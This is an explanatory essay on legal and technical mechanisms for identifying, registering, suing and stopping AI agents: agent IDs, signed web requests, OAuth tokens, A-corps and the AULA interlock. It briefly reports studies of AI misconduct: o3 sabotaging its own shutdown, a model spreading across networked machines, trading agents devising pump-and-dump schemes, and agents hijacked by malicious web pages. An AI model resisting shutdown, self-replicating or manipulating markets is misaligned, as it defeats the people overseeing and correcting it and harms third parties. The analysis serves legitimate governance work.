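*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published before most of these products existed, proposed an ID closer to a number plate. It would identify a particular instance of an AI system, defined roughly as one user's continuous session with it. Knowing only which model bought the tickets is like knowing only the make of the car that ran the light. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker hijacked one of them.

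An ID in this proposal has two parts. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the system followed by a code for the instance. The attributes are any other information that would help someone decide whether to deal with the agent, or help them investigate it afterwards. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that deployers start with three: the system's published safety documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

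The proposal would attach a user identifier only in high-stakes settings, such as when a company's agent controls critical infrastructure, and might show it only to government authorities. A ticket site could therefore see who deployed an agent without learning who the shopper was.

The proposal would treat a session that a user closes and later reloads as the same instance, with the same ID, because the earlier conversation still affects how the agent behaves. A model that a customer has retrained on new data would get a new system code linked to the original. But a user can shed a bad record by pasting the old conversation into a new session, and the deployer would have to compare users' private inputs to detect this.

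A website also needs a way to verify the IDs it receives. An attacker could alter a genuine ID on its way to the site, forge one in a deployer's name, or copy a real one and attach it to a different agent. The encryption that websites already use protects against alteration, and a digital signature from the deployer exposes forgeries. To stop copying, the deployer has to tie the ID cryptographically to what the agent sends. These measures don't guarantee that the ID's attributes are accurate. Chan and colleagues note, for example, that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its safety documentation.

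Deployers have little reason of their own to make their agents traceable, so others would have to demand it. A government could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. A shop could slow down agents without an ID, and a large company could refuse to deal with them. Similar pressure led websites to adopt encryption when browsers began warning users about sites without it.

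The paper recommends limited experiments rather than a universal requirement, concentrating on agents that move money or contact people. It claims only modest benefits. In its example of an agent that spawns others to make scam calls, police could probably find the culprit from network addresses anyway, so the IDs would mainly save time. Saving time matters a great deal while the agent is still placing orders, though it might matter little in a court case.

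### Signing a web request

Nobody has yet implemented the whole proposal. Its most developed part is the signature, which lets a website check which service sent a request. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests at the end of 2025.

It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical rules. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is adapting the standard for agents and other automated visitors. Its September 2026 draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, sets out the following steps:

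1. The company running the agent creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
2. When the agent contacts a website, its software signs part of the request with the private key. It also includes the address of the public key.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against it.
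4. If they match, the website can treat the address as the agent's identifier and allow, slow down or block its requests.

A match proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. According to the draft, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised what it is doing. A fraudster can register a web address, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If websites block that address, they can register another.

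The identifier is also tied to the service, not the individual user. Thousands of shoppers using the same agent may share one address and one key, and the draft discourages keys tied to an individual because websites could use them for tracking. In the terms of the 2024 proposal, the signature identifies the system or its deployer but not the instance.

The main difficulty for a court is that a basic signature does not prove what the agent ordered. The draft requires the signature to cover the website's address but not the body of the request, which normally contains the purchase order. The same signature would therefore be valid for an order of four tickets or forty. Anyone who intercepted it could also reuse it on the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends a lifetime of up to 24 hours.

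An agent can close this gap by signing a digest, a short fingerprint of the request body that changes if anyone alters the order. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated visitors only read pages, and the extra step would slow them down. That is sensible for reading, but a shop that may later need to prove what an agent bought should require a signed digest. The draft already lets a website reject a request and ask for a new signature.

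### Linking the agent to its user

A signature from the shopping service does not identify the shopper, so engineers are adapting OAuth for that purpose. OAuth is the standard that lets people give an app access to, for example, their calendar.

Suppose a shopper wants an agent to spend up to $400 on concert tickets. She logs in to a service that holds her account, such as her bank, and approves that limit. The service issues a token, a signed digital pass that can name her account, the agent, the permitted action and an expiry time. The agent presents the token to the ticket site, which checks the service's signature and refuses any order over $400. An OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2020 has separate fields for the person who gave permission and the software using it. The token can also list earlier agents if one passed the job to another.

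The token proves that the bank recorded this permission from this account. It would look the same if a thief had logged in with the shopper's password. It also doesn't prove that she wanted a particular purchase, because an agent hijacked by a malicious web page could buy the wrong tickets for $390 and stay within its permission. The ticket site also has to trust the bank's login checks, which is easier with a well-known bank than with an unfamiliar identity service.

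Other drafts would describe the agent itself. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a file in which an operator publishes its agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Unless somebody checks the file, it is only the operator's own description. The proposal also provides for a registry, which Meunier and Major describe as a list of the web addresses where agents publish their keys. A website could use the list to find an agent's keys, but an address alone does not show who is legally responsible for the agent.

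| Evidence | What it proves if genuine | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent string | Nothing, since anyone can copy it | Everything about the sender |
| Signed request | Someone with a key published at a certain address signed it | Who runs the agent, who is using it and, without a digest, what it ordered |
| OAuth token | An account gave the agent certain permissions | Who was using the account, and whether they wanted this purchase |
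| Agent card | The operator published a description | Whether the description is true |

None of the four identifies the answerable person. Even with perfect records of who built, deployed and used an agent, a court would have to decide which of them is legally responsible for the forty tickets. The plaintiff can use the records to find out whom to ask or sue.

### NIST starts inside the company

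In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, proposed a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The project would link each agent to the user who gave it authority and record the agent's actions under its own identity. NIST's questions for the public included how to tie an agent's action to a human's approval so firmly that nobody can later deny the link.

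That month NIST also launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes research on agent identity, according to IDMWORKS, a consultancy. The identity paper received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST put its next steps on the programme of a conference in November (Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

The project would start with agents inside businesses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for a possible later stage. Starting inside businesses is practical because a company that controls both the agent and the systems it uses can require the agent to identify itself to each system. But the ticket seller and the Philadelphia police had to deal with a stranger's agent, and the first stage of NIST's project would not help them. The planned result is a guide with worked examples, which businesses will not be required to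 follow.

### Tracing forty tickets

Suppose the shopper's agent buys forty tickets when the law allows four, and everyone uses the new technology. The ticket seller's log contains the order, the signature, and the web address where the seller found the key. The seller looks up the address, finds the shopping service's name on the home page, and sends the service the order number and time. The service finds the matching session and traces it to an account, and then to the shopper.

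This is much faster than going through the bank. The seller can write to the shopping service the day it notices the order and ask it to preserve its logs, before a judge rules. The seller will probably still need a subpoena to get the shopper's name.

Tracing an agent to the person behind it depends on five conditions: the site must have kept the signature, the address must lead to a real company, the company must find the right session, the session must lead to an account, and the account must belong to a real person. Even if each condition is met 90% of the time and failures are independent, the trace succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9^5).

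To strengthen the first link, the seller should save the signature, the public key, and the date it fetched the key. Companies replace their keys regularly, and the Web Bot Auth draft tells them to remove expired ones from the published list. Without a saved copy of the key, the seller might be unable to prove a year later that the signature was valid.

**Sub-agents.** The shopping agent may hand the payment to a specialist agent run by another company, which signs the order with its own key. A seller who traces the signature then reaches the second company, which may know only that the request came from the first. Chan and colleagues propose linking the IDs of parent and child agents to solve this. The OAuth extension can carry a similar chain. The Web Bot Auth draft lets several companies sign the same request, but their signatures do not show that one gave the other authority. Each extra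 company also adds a chance that someone failed to keep the record.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and operate an agent on a home computer or a rented server. There is then no separate deployer who could identify the user. The user can sign requests with a key published at an anonymous web address, or send them unsigned. To trace the user, the seller has only the network address, which may lead to a hosting company, and the payment card, which may lead to a bank.

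Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free encryption certificates. This would keep hobbyists from being locked out of sites that require an ID. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls a web address, so an ID issued on the same terms would reveal no more about who the applicant is.

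A thief who has the shopping service's private key can produce valid signatures, and the trail will lead to an innocent company. The draft has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The company can remove the key from its published list, but each website keeps accepting it until the site's saved copy of the list expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. A thief placing ten orders a minute could make 14,400 purchases from one site in that time. An online seller can reduce the risk by fetching the list again before accepting an unusually large order.

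A court willing to look beyond the signature should be able to tell from the shopping service's session records that the service never placed the thief's orders. Chan and colleagues warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed.

A hijacked agent is harder to spot, because the trail is genuine and leads to the right shopper. IDMWORKS cites NIST research from January 2025 in which new attacks on AI agents succeeded 81% of the time. Agents have changed since then, but a seller that has traced an order to a shopper should still check what the agent read before accusing her of breaking the law.

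### What drones broadcast

The United States already has an identification system for machines whose operators are out of sight. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule, most drones must broadcast an identifying number by radio while they fly, along with their position, height and speed. Drones with built-in Remote ID also broadcast the operator's position. Owners can add a separate module to an older drone, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the operator's position. The FAA began full enforcement in March 2024.

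Anyone nearby can pick up the signal with a suitable phone. The signal doesn't include the owner's name and address, which stay in the FAA's registration records and which the agency can share with police. A neighbour can therefore report a drone by number without learning who owns it, much as a pedestrian can report a car's number plate.

Tyler Brennan, who flew drones and ran a company that sold them, challenged the rule, arguing that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim. It held that drone pilots generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of their drones and control stations during a flight, which normally takes place in the open. Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole rather than a particular use of it, so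 the decision leaves room for a challenge if the government stores the broadcasts to track someone's movements over a long period.

The drone rule is a good model for agents because it makes a number public while keeping the name behind it private. It also exempts recreational drones weighing 250 grams or less, and lawmakers could similarly exempt agents that only read public pages.

The court's reasoning applies less well to online agents. A drone flies in public view, but an agent may be doing something private for its user, such as reading about a disease or comparing divorce lawyers. An ID that recorded those visits would reveal far more than a drone's position does. US courts have also long protected anonymous speech, which an agent may help someone write. A government that required IDs for all agent traffic could not rely on *Brennan* to defend the requirement.

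Remote ID also shows that an identifier is of little use if officials cannot look it up. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in investigations. The FAA was preparing resources to help police but had no timetable for releasing them. An agent ID would need a working lookup service, and police trained to use it, from the day it became compulsory.

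### Surveillance and sealed names

Agent IDs can threaten privacy even if nobody publishes users' names. If an agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a job site and a political party, those organisations can combine their records to build a profile of its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs could work like the cookies that track people across the web. They also foresee companies ranking users by how risky their agents seem, and governments forcing deployers to reveal who is behind an agent. People who rely on an agent because of a disability would find it especially hard to opt out.

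One reply is to give an agent a different identifier for every website. The pharmacy and the job site could not match the identifiers, but the deployer could still connect each one to the user's account. A shop could no longer check whether the same agent had misbehaved elsewhere, which was part of the appeal of IDs. The deployer could instead collect complaints about all of an agent's identifiers and suspend the agent if there were enough of them. This would require a deployer that acts on complaints against its own paying customers.

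The user's name can also stay sealed until a court orders its disclosure. American courts similarly protect people who post anonymously online. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required a company seeking a critic's name to try to notify the critic and to produce evidence for its claim. The judge then had to weigh the strength of the case against the critic's right to speak anonymously. A judge could apply the same test to the shopper, giving her a chance to object before the ticket seller learned her name.

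Critics can object that sealing an identity protects people only if the company holding it is secure and the courts are independent. Hackers can steal the list that matches identifiers to accounts, and a court order offers little protection in a country whose judges do as the government tells them. For people whose agents are run by a commercial service, this danger mostly exists already, because the service knows its customers and a court can order it to name them. The danger would be new for people who run their own agents, because giving them sealed identities would require someone to collect names that nobody holds today.

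That is a good reason to require IDs only when an agent can directly harm someone else, such as by spending money or contacting strangers. The Philadelphia form is a harder case because police want tips from witnesses who are too frightened to give a name, some of whom may prefer to have an agent write the message. Requiring a sealed name there could scare them off. A notice that software submitted the tip would have been enough to warn a detective in July, without exposing a real witness.

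Sealing the shopper's name slows the legal process, but the seller does not need the name to get the agent stopped. The seller can send the identifier to the deployer, which can pause that session within minutes while the shopper stays anonymous. The court can take a few weeks to decide whether the seller may learn who she is.

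## Registering agents so that they can be served and sued

An identifier may be enough to get an agent's session paused, but a lawsuit needs a defendant with a name and an address. A signature on an order for forty tickets leads at best to a web address, and nobody can serve a summons on a cryptographic key. For companies, a public register solves this problem, and several scholars now want one for AI agents. They disagree about whether it should list the agent, the company behind it, or a new kind of company that agents would run.

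### What a company register provides

A company doing business in a US state files its name and the name and address of a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers on its behalf. Anyone suing the company looks up the agent and sends the papers to that address. The plaintiff does not have to track down the shareholders first, as Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*.

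Registration can make a company possible to serve and sue while revealing very little about it. Delaware does not require a limited liability company to name its owners when it registers, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026). The register entry also doesn't show whether the company has any money.

If a registered company runs the shopping service, the ticket seller can already serve that company. A register of agents would help mainly when the seller cannot tell who runs the agent, or when the operator is a private individual with an anonymous web address.

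### A public register of agents

Hadfield wants legislatures to require public registration of AI agents, and describes two forms it could take. In one, the law makes the user or the developer responsible for the agent, and the register shows where to serve that person or company. In the other, the agent becomes a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued directly. It would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. She sees a "reasonable chance" that markets will eventually need legal personhood for agents, because tracing every transaction to an individual is expensive and that individual may have been unable to foresee what the agent did.

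Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work. A government could then revoke the registration of an agent that broke the law, and law-abiding businesses would turn it away. The program could still keep running and dealing with anyone who didn't check, so Hadfield's description of this as a form of "off-switch" overstates its effect.

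Hadfield has also proposed a lighter scheme with Hendrycks and Wu in AI Frontiers. A third-party registry would hold a profile of each agent, and businesses could check as much of it as they liked. A neutral custodian could hold sensitive details until a legal process required their release. The scheme needs no new legislation, so it could start sooner. But a private scheme can bind only those who take part, as she acknowledges, so it would do less for outsiders such as the Philadelphia police.

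A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would register companies instead of individual agents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), providers would certify to the Federal Trade Commission that they meet duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity, and certain online platforms would have to let registered providers' agents work on their services. The ticket seller could use this register to find the provider, but would still need the provider's records to find the shopper.

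The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems and their providers. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the database probably leaves out most agents.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues say a register that links each act to a human or company provides only "thin" identity. "Thick" identity means telling AI actors apart by grouping the copies and sub-agents that pursue the same goals.

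They argue that the law will need both. If a shop worker commits murder, the law punishes the worker, whether or not the employer is also liable, because no employer can foresee or watch everything its staff do. The user of an AI agent cannot supervise its every decision either, so the law should be able to deter the agent directly. That requires penalising the right agent. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does, so if Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change how Betty behaves.

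Agents are hard to tell apart because one agent can start many copies of itself, bring in models from other companies, and shut them all down within minutes. The copies may share a goal or compete, and researchers cannot reliably determine an agent's goals from the numbers that make up its model.

### A company that AIs run

Arbel and colleagues avoid having to decide which copies of an AI belong together by proposing the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Allowing A-corps would be a smaller legal change than it sounds, because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software.

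An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. The owner would give a managing AI the private key, and the manager could issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. These would work much like OAuth tokens, except that a shop would check them against a national registry. The A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would not recognise any AI actor below the A-corp.

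If the shopper's A-corp bought forty tickets, the seller could sue it and collect from its funds without knowing who she was. It is less clear when the seller could learn her name. Arbel and colleagues want A-corps to disclose their owners publicly, but they also compare the certificate to a credit card, whose issuer doesn't reveal who holds it unless legal process compels disclosure. Public disclosure would deny the shopper that privacy.

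### Would an A-corp respond to a lawsuit?

The boldest claim in *How to Count AIs* is that A-corps would generally follow the law even if none of the AIs running them cared about it. The argument has five premises:

1. AI agents pursue goals and change course when the costs change.
2. They need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal.
3. An A-corp's resources are available only to AIs with its keys, so the managing AI will share broad powers only with AIs that have the same goals.
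4. A-corps whose managers share the keys unwisely will waste their money and fail.
5. Courts will take money from A-corps that cause harm.

If all five hold, the surviving A-corps will behave like single actors and avoid causing harm in order to protect their resources.

Some evidence supports the first premise. Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online in which language models adjust to changing legal penalties. But reacting to a penalty described in a prompt is easier than anticipating a lawsuit that may come a year later. Arbel and colleagues also cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when researchers told it to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down. An agent so sensitive to wording may not respond consistently to the threat of liability.

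The second premise fits a long-running business better than a shopping agent that finishes in ten minutes and has no further use for money. An agent might also steal what it needs. Blycha and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, although the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into.

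Arbel and colleagues concede that the owner can undermine the third premise by withdrawing the A-corp's money as dividends. An owner who tops up the account after every loss would also weaken the incentive, because the penalty would fall on the owner rather than the AI.

The fourth premise explains why wasteful A-corps would disappear, but not why dishonest ones would. An A-corp that cheats strangers and rarely gets caught could outlast an honest competitor. *How to Count AIs* itself cites trading agents that developed, unprompted, "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which a trader inflates the price of a share before selling it.

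The fifth premise fails when the harm is larger than the A-corp's funds. If an act has a probability *p* of leading to a court award of *D*, and the A-corp has assets of *A*, its expected loss is:

*p* × the smaller of *D* and *A*

A shortcut might earn an A-corp $2,000 but have a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, for which a court would certainly hold it liable. The expected damage is $10,000, so the A-corp should not take the shortcut. But if it has only $5,000, its expected loss is just $500, and the shortcut is profitable. It would need more than $20,000 before the expected loss exceeded the gain.

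The argument is therefore plausible for a well-funded A-corp that expects to operate for years in a market where victims can easily sue, but weak for the small, short-lived agents that most people are likely to use. Arbel and colleagues report no test of a working A-corp.

### Putting up money in advance

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) addresses the shortage of funds more directly by proposing three tiers of voluntary registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier records details such as the agent's function and the deployer responsible for it, and offers legal protections in return. The full tier requires a surety bond, which guarantees payment of claims up to a set amount, and an agreed way to resolve disputes. The records would also help insurers set premiums.

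In the example above, a bond of $20,000 from the A-corp's own money would make the shortcut unprofitable, though a victim who suffered $100,000 of damage would still be $75,000 short. The bigger weakness is that registration is voluntary. Careful deployers have the most to gain from it, and a fraudster would not register. As Blycha and colleagues describe the tiers, the responsible deployer appears only in the standard tier, so the basic tier may not help with service either.

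### Checking authority before each act

Blycha and colleagues want to stop an unauthorised act before it happens. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would work as follows:

1. Someone registers the agent as a "legal object", an entry tied to both the running software and an identified person or company.
2. That person signs "smart legal instruments", which are contracts or policies that pair ordinary legal wording with clauses that software can test.
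3. Before each act the instruments govern, a component attached to the agent, called the legal interlock, tests the act against those clauses. It allows the act, refuses it, forwards it to a central control system, or refers it to a human.
4. If the agent is dealing with another organisation, that organisation's software checks the agent's authority too. Both sides send signed records of their decisions for comparison.

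The shopper's instrument could set a limit of four tickets, and the interlock would block an order for forty. Blocking the order is better for everyone than a lawsuit afterwards, but it works only for problems that somebody anticipated. A spending limit would not stop an agent from misleading customers about prices. For a standard such as "do not mislead", the instrument can name a human or another AI model to judge each case, which brings back some of the delay and uncertainty that software was meant to remove.

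AULA's public register would contain no names. It would show that an identified person stands behind the agent and that nobody has revoked its registration. The registrar would know the person's name and would disclose it when local law provided for disclosure. A business that has a contract with the agent's principal would already know whom to serve, but a stranger would have to ask the registrar. This would protect the shopper's privacy better than an ordinary company register does, but it would make a lawsuit slower.

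### Withdrawing authority

Under AULA, the responsible person can revoke an agent's authority. A breach of contract, unauthorised copying or a decision by a "binding authority", which presumably includes a court, can also trigger revocation. The control system notifies the agent's interlock, which refuses every further act that the instruments govern. Any sub-agents' credentials also stop working, because they derive from the agent's own. The system records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, so a court could see how long compliance took.

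Like a stolen signing key, a revoked credential can keep working at any business that has not yet received the revocation, until the credential expires. Shorter credential lifetimes are safer, but they mean that an agent that loses contact with the control system must stop sooner.

Revocation may also not take full legal effect at once, because under the common law a principal who has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound by its dealings with people who do not know that the authority has ended. Businesses could agree by contract that a recorded revocation counts as notice, but Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that it might take legislation to bind anyone else.

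The system can revoke an agent's legal authority without the agent's cooperation, or narrow its powers instead if stopping it completely would cause serious losses. But the program may keep running after its authority is revoked. A revoked agent could still have sent the false murder tip, because the police form did not check for authority.

### What AULA has yet to prove

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes the design's limits. A badly drafted instrument can do more harm than it prevents. For most acts, comparing records detects a disagreement only after the act. A contract between two companies may leave injured third parties to rely on ordinary negligence law. A human can approve a request without reading it, and an operator determined to stay outside the system can.

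The technical work is also incomplete. Blycha and colleagues have yet to publish a full specification or measure how much delay the checks add. They still need a formal account of the attacks that AULA could withstand, including cases where an interlock hides its own records or two companies collude. Simulations comparing AULA with existing controls are under way at a supercomputing centre but have produced no results yet. The claim that AULA prevents certain failures "by construction" therefore describes a design goal. The paper also invites governments to hold commercially confidential discussions about building the system, which is another reason to wait for independent tests.

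### The proposals compared

| | Hadfield's public register | A-corps | Werbach's tiers | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes on the register | The agent, with an accountable person or as a legal person itself | A corporation with human owners | The agent, with its deployer from the second tier | The agent, tied to an identified person |
| What is compulsory | Registration, and checks by businesses | Eventually the same, for agents acting in public | Nothing | Registration for agents whose acts have real consequences |
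| Whom a plaintiff can serve | The accountable person, or the agent if it is a legal person | The A-corp | Probably the deployer, from the second tier | The identified person, once the plaintiff has the name |
| How authority ends | The government revokes the registration | The manager cancels tokens, or the law dissolves the A-corp | Mainly claims on the bond and other remedies after a breach | The control system revokes the credentials |
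| What happens to unregistered agents | Businesses should refuse them | Exclusion from mainstream finance, and penalties | They can operate without the legal protections | Participating organisations refuse them |

### Is existing law enough?

Some scholars doubt that agents need new legal mechanisms. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that the law already has well-developed ways of getting an agent to do what its principal wants. In another paper, they argued that responsibility should stay with humans and the firms that deploy the software. Courts can often hold them responsible without a register. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The EU's revised product liability rules also take into account that a product may keep learning after it is sold.

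In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) finds existing agency law inadequate for AI agents but would adapt it rather than abandon it. Kolt (2026) is more doubtful, because monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

Air Canada's customer knew whom to sue, though, and the ticket seller may not know. Existing law is probably adequate for most claims once the plaintiff has found the deployer. This supports a simple register that names an accountable person, but not the creation of A-corps, at least until there is better evidence that AIs respond to liability.

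### Small developers and empty companies

Paying $500 a year to register would be trivial for a company with a million users but could exceed everything a hobbyist's agent ever spends. AULA would cost more than a filing fee, since someone has to draft the instruments and run the software. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their scheme, limited to high-risk fields such as finance and health care. A spending threshold would be simpler. Registration could even help small developers if, as under the AI AGENT Act, it gave their agents access to platforms that might otherwise block them.

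Limited liability creates the opposite problem, because it lets a wealthy owner put a risky agent in an A-corp that holds almost no money. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, on the grounds that they would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can "pierce the veil" and make owners pay if they underfund a company or use it to hide fraud. But a seller who has lost a few thousand dollars could easily spend more than that proving underfunding or fraud.

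Registration would be a better time to settle the question. Owners could have limited liability only if the A-corp carried enough insurance for the harm it could plausibly cause. Otherwise, they would be personally liable for whatever the A-corp couldn't pay. Arbel and colleagues are open to unlimited liability if experience shows that owners need a stronger incentive.

### Agents that stay off the register

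Most of these schemes rely on businesses to refuse unregistered agents. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that some businesses would rather not check whether an agent is registered, and proposes making them jointly liable if they don't. That would work on a bank, but not on a seller of illegal goods. It also wouldn't help someone harmed by an unregistered agent when no transaction took place.

Even an honest shop can check an agent's registration only if it knows it is dealing with an agent. Arbel and colleagues promise that humans buying things for themselves would face no new identity checks, so an agent that passes for a human, as some already can, would avoid the registration check. Blycha and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with "liveness checks" to confirm that other visitors are human. Those checks would burden every human customer, which is hard to justify when someone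 is buying a pair of socks but reasonable when they are ordering forty tickets.

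## Serving and enforcing an order against an online agent

Until a register of agents exists, the ticket seller has to rely on the rules courts already use for defendants who are hard to find. The seller must find somebody to sue, serve them, and have the agent stopped. Two cryptocurrency cases from 2022 are useful precedents for the first two steps. In both, the plaintiff could see what the software had done but could not serve the people behind it in the usual way.

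### Papers in a help chat

In September 2022 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued Ooki DAO over an unregistered platform for leveraged bets on cryptocurrencies. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that votes on decisions with digital tokens and carries them out through software on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Two founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, had run the platform through a company before handing control to the token holders in 2021. The DAO had no address or officers, and the CFTC alleged that the founders had handed over control to make the platform "enforcement-proof".

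The CFTC put its complaint in the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted it in the discussion forum. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved this method of service, and four crypto groups objected. He responded to their objections in *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022).

The groups argued first that a DAO is a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Orrick replied that the token holders controlled administrator keys that let them change the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. The CFTC was suing the group for how it used those keys. California law recognises a group as an unincorporated association if its members share a purpose, they act under a common name, and fairness requires treating the group as a legal entity. Orrick found that fairness required this here because "someone must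 be responsible" for an unregistered platform.

The second objection was that a chat message is not proper service. When the ordinary methods are unavailable, a California court can approve any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". The DAO had given the public no way to contact it except through the website, and its members usually discussed proposals in the forum before voting. They had also discussed the lawsuit there and held an informal vote on how to respond.

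After the CFTC revealed at a December hearing that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, Orrick ordered the agency to serve them too. That makes the case weaker support for service by chat alone. Service took effect 89 days after the CFTC filed its complaint.

### A summons in a crypto wallet

LCX, a cryptocurrency company in Liechtenstein, lost about $8 million to hackers in January 2022. It traced nearly $1.3 million to a wallet, a publicly visible blockchain account with no name attached. LCX's lawyers created a token containing a link to the court papers and sent it to the wallet on 6 June. Nine days later, two lawyers appeared in court for the wallet's unnamed holders.

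In *LCX AG v 1.274M U.S. Dollar Coin* (2022), Judge Andrea Masley of the New York Supreme Court held that serving the holders through their crypto wallet was valid, because LCX could not have known where they lived. They had also used the wallet as recently as 31 May and were likely to return for the $1.3 million in it. She ordered the holders' law firm to name its client within 48 hours, because attorney-client privilege does not usually cover a client's identity.

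By the time the lawyers appeared, 256 visitors had clicked the link, not counting bots. The clicks are weak evidence of notice, since anyone browsing the blockchain could have found the link, and the lawyers' appearance is much better evidence.

In *People v Unknown Parties in Ownership and/or Control of Digital Wallet Addresses* (2025), another New York judge followed that decision. The state's attorney general was suing over a fake job scheme that took cryptocurrency from people including recent immigrants. Her office had tried 14 telephone numbers and four email addresses without getting a postal address. It then sent tokens to three wallets, and some of the tokens had the description "YOU ARE HEREBY SUMMONED". The wallets' coins had been frozen since April 2024, more than 13 months before the judge approved this method of service.

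### An inbox with no known owner

Suppose the seller knows only an email address that the agent uses for its orders. These rulings suggest that a court might allow service there if the seller has tried the usual methods and can show that a person is likely to see the message. All three come from trial courts, though, so other courts need not follow them.

It is hard to show that anyone will see a summons sent to an agent. People read Ooki DAO's forum, and the holders of LCX's stolen coins had a reason to check their wallet, but an agent may handle its inbox entirely by itself. The only visitor might then be a bot, and LCX's lawyers excluded bots from their count of visitors. If the agent replies "Thank you, I have received your summons", that proves delivery but not that a human knows about the lawsuit.

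The seller could strengthen the case by showing that somebody recently added money to the agent's account or changed its instructions. It would also help to use several channels at once, such as the inbox, a message that the hosting company passes to its customer, and a notice through the payment provider. The lawsuit still needs a defendant, and because one anonymous owner is not an association, the seller would have to sue a "John Doe", as LCX did.

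A court should be willing to accept service through the agent's inbox if all other methods have failed and the owner offers no other contact. Otherwise, owners could avoid lawsuits by letting software read their mail. Because this risks a judgment against someone who never heard of the case, the court should be ready to reopen the case if the owner appears later with a believable explanation.

### Whom an injunction binds

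Under Federal Rule 65(d)(2), an injunction binds the parties, their staff and anyone actively working with them, provided they have actual notice of it. That notice can take any form, so once the seller has an injunction against the shopper, an email could be enough to notify the shopping service. The order must also describe the forbidden act in reasonable detail. "Stop the agent" is probably too vague, but an engineer would know what to change if the order said "buy no more than four tickets to any event, through any account."

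It is less certain whether the rule applies to the companies that keep an agent running. Ooki DAO never defended itself, and in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542. The *Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) also ordered any American web host or domain registrar with actual notice to take down the DAO's trading pages, preserve its documents and tell the CFTC about any other sites. In its announcement, the CFTC (2023) emphasised the finding that a DAO is a "person" under commodities law.

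The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, took a narrower view of the rule in *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010). A family had won an injunction against the people who wrote defamatory posts, but the website refused to remove them. The court held that simply leaving the posts up was not active participation. A company hosting an agent does more, because its computers carry out each new step and it charges for the computing time. The host should therefore be easier to bring under the rule, but a cautious plaintiff would name it as a defendant, or at least ask the judge to mention hosts in the order.

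### Who can stop it

| Who | What they can stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own session | Copies that the agent has started elsewhere |
| Deployer | Any session or account on its service | The same user's agents on other services |
| Model company | The deployer's access to the model | The agent, if the deployer switches to another model |
| Host | The computer the agent runs on | Copies with other hosts |
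| Payment provider | Further spending | Anything that costs nothing, such as sending messages |
| Target site | Access to that site | Activity everywhere else |

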